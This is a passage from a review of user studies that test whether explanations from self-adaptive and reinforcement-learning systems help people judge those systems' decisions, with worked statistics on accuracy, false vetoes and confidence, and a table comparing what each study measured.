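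Garlan's example of a robot choosing a route illustrates the task. The robot's route takes 5 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions, and a more direct route takes 4 minutes with 0.4. If the profile sets the cost at $1 per second and $200 per collision, and intrusiveness is left out, the robot's route costs 300 + 40 = $340 and the direct route costs 240 + 80 = $320, so the participant should reject the robot's choice. At $400 per collision, the totals are $380 and $400, so the participant should accept it.

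The explanations helped considerably. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that turns a sum of coefficients, *x*, into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sum starts at 0.75, gains 1.34 if the participant gets explanations, and loses 1.01 if the route does not fit the profile. For an average participant and question, this gives:

| | Correct when the route fits | Correct when it does not |
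|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% (*x* = 0.75) | 44% (*x* = −0.26) |
| Explanation | 89% (*x* = 2.09) | 75% (*x* = 1.08) |

Sukkerd and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.8, but they misread it as meaning that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct. For routes that fitted, people without explanations were already right 68% of the time, and 3.8 times that would be 258%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and for these routes they rose from 2.12 to 8.08 with explanations. The chance of being right rose by a factor of 1.3 for these routes and 1.7 for the others.

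The corrected effect is still large. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.03 to 7.12. If the 44% figure is accurate, people with explanations would have recognised 61% of the unsuitable routes at the lower end of that interval and 85% at the upper end.

### Better judgement, not just more acceptance

If we treat rejecting an unsuitable route as stopping a bad adaptation, and rejecting a suitable one as a false veto, explanations raised the catch rate from 44% to 75% and lowered the false-veto rate from 32% to 11%. Sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.9. Explanations that only persuaded people to accept more routes would have lowered both rates.

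The overall improvement is more certain than how it divides between catches and false vetoes. The regression assumes that explanations multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount for both kinds of route. The researchers checked this assumption and found no significant difference, but with 297 answers they could have missed a moderate one.

The results also call for caution because half the routes were bad, and most operators would see far fewer bad decisions. Suppose the same rates of intervention applied in the invented month when 10 of the news website's 100 decisions were bad. Without explanations, the operator would stop about 4 of the bad decisions and 29 of the good ones. With explanations, those figures would be 7 and 10. That is much better, but more than half of the interventions would still be mistakes.

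### Confidence was a poor guide

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. For routes that fitted the profile, confidence averaged 2.83 without explanations. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.74).

Confidence was almost the same for suitable and unsuitable routes, with the estimate 0.01 lower for unsuitable ones. People without explanations were therefore about as confident on the routes they usually got wrong as on those they usually got right. This is a problem for any system that gives explanations only on request, because an operator who feels certain has little reason to ask.

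Sukkerd and colleagues also combined accuracy and confidence in a score from −4 to +4, which rises with confidence in correct answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones. For unsuitable routes, their model gives an average score of −0.24 without explanations and +1.48 with them. Explanations raised both confidence and accuracy, and accuracy rose enough to justify the added confidence.

The experiment did not measure trust in the robot, although the paper presents trust as a main reason for explaining decisions. It measured understanding only indirectly, since a participant could add up two prices and reject the robot's route without knowing which priorities the robot had used. The results are better evidence of how well participants could tell good decisions from bad ones, which is part of oversight.

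### Why the explanations helped

The explanation group received more information as well as more text. It saw alternative routes with their expected consequences, while the other group had to find alternatives on the map and estimate the consequences themselves. In the example where each collision costs $200, anyone who sees the direct route's figures only has to compare $340 with $320.

The study had no third group that saw the alternatives in a plain table, without the robot's sentences, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. If a table worked just as well, developers could skip the sentences and concentrate on computing good alternatives.

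How the method chooses alternatives may also explain some of the remaining errors. It looks for one alternative per quality attribute, so the explanation may leave out the only route that suits the participant better than the robot's. A participant who found that every alternative shown was worse could then reasonably, but wrongly, accept the robot's choice.

All the bad routes in the experiment were bad because the robot's priorities were wrong, which corresponds to a badly chosen weight on the news website. No route was based on faulty predictions or ignored something important. Participants could therefore rely on the robot's figures, and the cost profile covered everything that mattered, whereas an operator during the flood can't count on either.

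The task also differed from supervising a live system. Participants never had to reverse an action already under way, they could use a calculator, and the paper mentions no time limit. The researchers also gave them their priorities, which made it possible to score the answers. A real operator may have only a vague idea of how many dollars an hour the images are worth.

### Finding planted faults

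*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) reports a study of an explanation tool for developers of reinforcement learners, with sessions of about an hour. The researchers deliberately introduced faults by replacing the learner's decisions at 10 chosen steps in each task. They then measured the share of these abnormal decisions that participants identified.

Their second measure is the share of participants' reports that were wrong, whereas a false-veto rate is the share of good decisions that participants reported. The two can differ greatly. In the invented month with 17 interventions, the false-veto rate was only 10%, although 53% of the interventions were wrong. Researchers who publish only one of these figures should also give the number of good decisions, so that readers can calculate the other.

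The third measure was how the learner's performance changed after the researchers changed the decisions that participants had reported. This measure is useful because it takes consequences into account. A participant who finds one disastrous decision may improve the outcome more than somebody who finds five harmless ones. Operators of the news website could be judged the same way, by running a simulation with and without their interventions.

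The planted faults were probably easier to explain than many real ones. When researchers replace a learner's decision, the new action usually has a low estimated value, so a chart of action values can reveal the fault. But when the website drops the evacuation maps, the chart shows nothing unusual, because that action has the highest estimated value.

The study also asked participants, on a seven-point scale, whether the tool helped them pinpoint the learner's limitations. Their answers measure what they believe they learned. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* also treats higher win rates as a sign that people know a learner's limitations or trust it appropriately. Win rates are more objective, but they can't separate knowledge from trust, and a participant's skill at the task could also affect them.

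### Software engineers and a learner's dashboard

There are two versions of the user study of XRL-DINE, the dashboard that breaks a learner's action values down by goal. In the first, from 2023, Metzger and colleagues studied how quickly and accurately 54 software engineers from universities and companies completed tasks with the dashboard, and how useful and easy to use the engineers found it.

Such a study needs a comparison group, because engineers may do well simply because the questions are easy. The journal version of 2024 has one. Metzger and colleagues divided 73 software engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it, and analysed four things:

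- how well the engineers answered concrete questions about the learner's decisions
- how confident they were that their answers were right
- how useful and easy to use they found the dashboard
- how they actually used it.

The first measure tests understanding directly, since the questions have right and wrong answers. It suits XRL-DINE well because, under Metzger and colleagues' definitions, the dashboard's elements are information from which people can work out the causes of a decision, rather than explanations in themselves. Inspecting the charts can't show whether people will succeed.

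Measuring confidence as well as accuracy can also show whether the dashboard made engineers more confident but no more accurate, which might lead them to stop looking for faults too early. The usage records could help explain a poor score, because a chart that nobody opened needs a different fix from one that people opened and misread.

None of the four measures shows how often people catch a bad decision. An engineer could correctly answer that the system didn't add servers because of their cost, without being asked whether that was a good decision. This limit is reasonable for a tool meant mainly for debugging. Metzger and colleagues want to help developers find mistakes in the reward function, and developers have time to investigate after working out what the learner did. An operator, however, has to judge the decision while it can still be reversed.

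### Thinking aloud about robot routes

Nilsson's study of the route-planning tool he built at Chalmers was more exploratory. He first interviewed seven people about how hard it is to predict a robot's route from its weights. In each task, they had 45 seconds to find the best route on a very small map and had to describe their thoughts as they worked.

Four of the seven said the time limit kept them from solving the tasks accurately. One said that when the values were close, it became "essentially a guessing game". People with little mathematical education had trouble with the cost function itself, and others understood it but made mistakes in the many small calculations. Nilsson also found that misunderstandings often came from overconfidence. These problems would probably be worse for an operator, who may have a similar amount of time and a much larger system to think about.

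In the second round, seven people solved harder tasks by hand and then checked their answers with the tool. They could not satisfactorily explain the robot's choice of route without the tool, except when a single attribute had all the weight. Their explanations improved from task to task when they used it. They sometimes understood a decision before realising that they did.

Participants also rated how much each feature helped. All seven named the list of costs among their favourites, because it let them compare routes without doing the arithmetic. They found that the drawings of several routes helped them save time and that the text helped them avoid mathematics. This agrees with the results of Sukkerd and colleagues, who found that people were better at judging a decision once they could see the costs of the alternatives.

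The study can't establish how much the tool improved understanding, though. Everyone worked by hand before using the tool, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The study had no control group or statistical test, although the thesis concludes that the tool can "significantly mitigate" the difficulties. Four of the seven evaluators had also suggested features for the tool in the first round, so they may have been inclined to like the features they had asked for.

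The participants came from Nilsson's contacts and included three managers or product owners, two students, a developer and a software architect. Only one had worked with self-adaptive systems. The interviews are therefore most useful for suggesting what to put on an operator's screen and what might go wrong there.

The tool lists which attributes share the same best route, and participants often considered such a route superior because it served several purposes. This finding deserves a proper test, because counting the attributes that favour each option can mislead an operator. In Wohlrab and colleagues' example, the robot correctly took a route that was worse on two of three attributes, and an operator who relied on counting would wrongly overrule that decision.

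### Developers testing their own system

The data-mirroring network's own developers evaluated the history-aware feedback layer, although the abstract describes a validation by an expert in self-adaptive systems. The developers already knew how the network worked and what its charts meant.

The user's successful change of priority shows that the controls work and that the displayed history has enough information for a knowledgeable person to find the problem. But one success is not enough to estimate how often users would catch problems or wrongly reject sound decisions. The run did not compare this user with someone who had the controls but not the history, or test whether the user would resist a tempting but unnecessary change.

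Parra-Ullauri and colleagues divide explanation into generation, communication and reception, and say they built only the first two stages. They call for further research with users who have different levels of expertise, and with users under stress or a heavy workload.

Their immediate plan was to use the Technology Acceptance Model, a questionnaire method about how useful and easy to use people find a system and whether they intend to use it. The answers would help predict whether operators adopt the feedback layer, but not whether they raise the right priority at the right time, because an operator might gladly use a control that makes the network worse.

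### Studies of questions and explanations

Researchers run some studies with people before they build an explanation method, to help them design it. For example, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* draws on a collection of users' questions, and Krarup and colleagues later studied how people explain differences between plans.

These studies are good evidence of what people want to know and how they talk about plans, but they don't measure whether such explanations improve people's judgements. Someone may ask "why not add servers?" and be satisfied with an answer that leaves out the evacuation maps.

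Gajcin and colleagues cite earlier controlled studies in which counterfactual explanations improved people's understanding of a learning system and supported their decisions. But they note that researchers had so far applied these explanations to reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### No standard way to evaluate explanations

These studies are hard to compare because researchers asked participants to do something different in each one. In their 2026 review of 105 studies, Beyer and colleagues found no unified standard for evaluating explanations. Researchers chose whatever measure seemed sensible for their own application. The review puts evaluation first on its research agenda, covering both how to measure the quality of an explanation and how to standardise the measurement.

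Many researchers avoid testing explanations with people because it is slow, expensive and hard to organise. Instead, they calculate scores for qualities such as an explanation's similarity to a baseline, its readability and its fidelity, which they can also do while still developing a method. According to Beyer and colleagues, none of the work on self-explaining systems had yet tested robustness, for example whether a small change in the input produces a very different explanation.

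The evaluation of EARL in August 2026 shows the value and limits of calculated scores. Gajcin and colleagues measured how long each method took and whether the alternative situations it produced were possible. They did not need a user study to establish that a 191-second search is slow. They also scored how close each alternative situation was to the real one. The four methods scored between 0.557 and 0.567, and only a test with people could determine whether so small a difference matters to them.

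EARL's logging could make that test easier because it records the learner's actions, the explanations and the simulation's responses in real time. If developers added the operator's interventions to the log, they could see which explanation was on screen when the operator stopped a good decision or missed a bad one.

Beyer and colleagues report that when researchers do test people, they typically have them complete a task twice, once with explanations and once without. They then ask whether the explanations helped, or measure performance, such as the time or number of clicks the task took. Nilsson's second round followed much the same pattern. Having half of the participants start with the explanations would help separate the benefit of the explanations from that of practice.

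Completion time and click counts suit tasks that everybody eventually completes correctly. They can mislead as measures of supervision, because an operator who accepts every decision is fast and hardly clicks. The proportion of correct answers can also mislead when most decisions are good, because the same operator would score well. Sukkerd and colleagues avoided this problem by including equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable routes and analysing whether a route's suitability affected people's answers.

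The table lists what each study measured. "Live test" means a test of working operators who supervised a live system that made faulty adaptations.

| Study | People | Understanding | Trust | Oversight | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukkerd and colleagues | 99 crowd workers | Indirectly | No, but confidence in their own answers | In part: telling good routes from bad | No |
| *Decisions that Explain Themselves* | Developers of reinforcement learners | Self-rating and, indirectly, win rates | Indirectly, through win rates | In part: finding planted faults | No |
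| Metzger and colleagues | 73 software engineers | Yes: questions about decisions | No, but confidence in their own answers | No | No |
| Nilsson | 7 evaluators, mostly from technology jobs | In part: spoken explanations and ratings | No | No | No |
| Parra-Ullauri and colleagues | Developers from the research team | Not separately | No | One successful intervention in a simulation | No |
| *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* | Users questioning finished plans | No: collected their questions | No | No | No |
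| Gajcin and colleagues | None | No | No | No | No |
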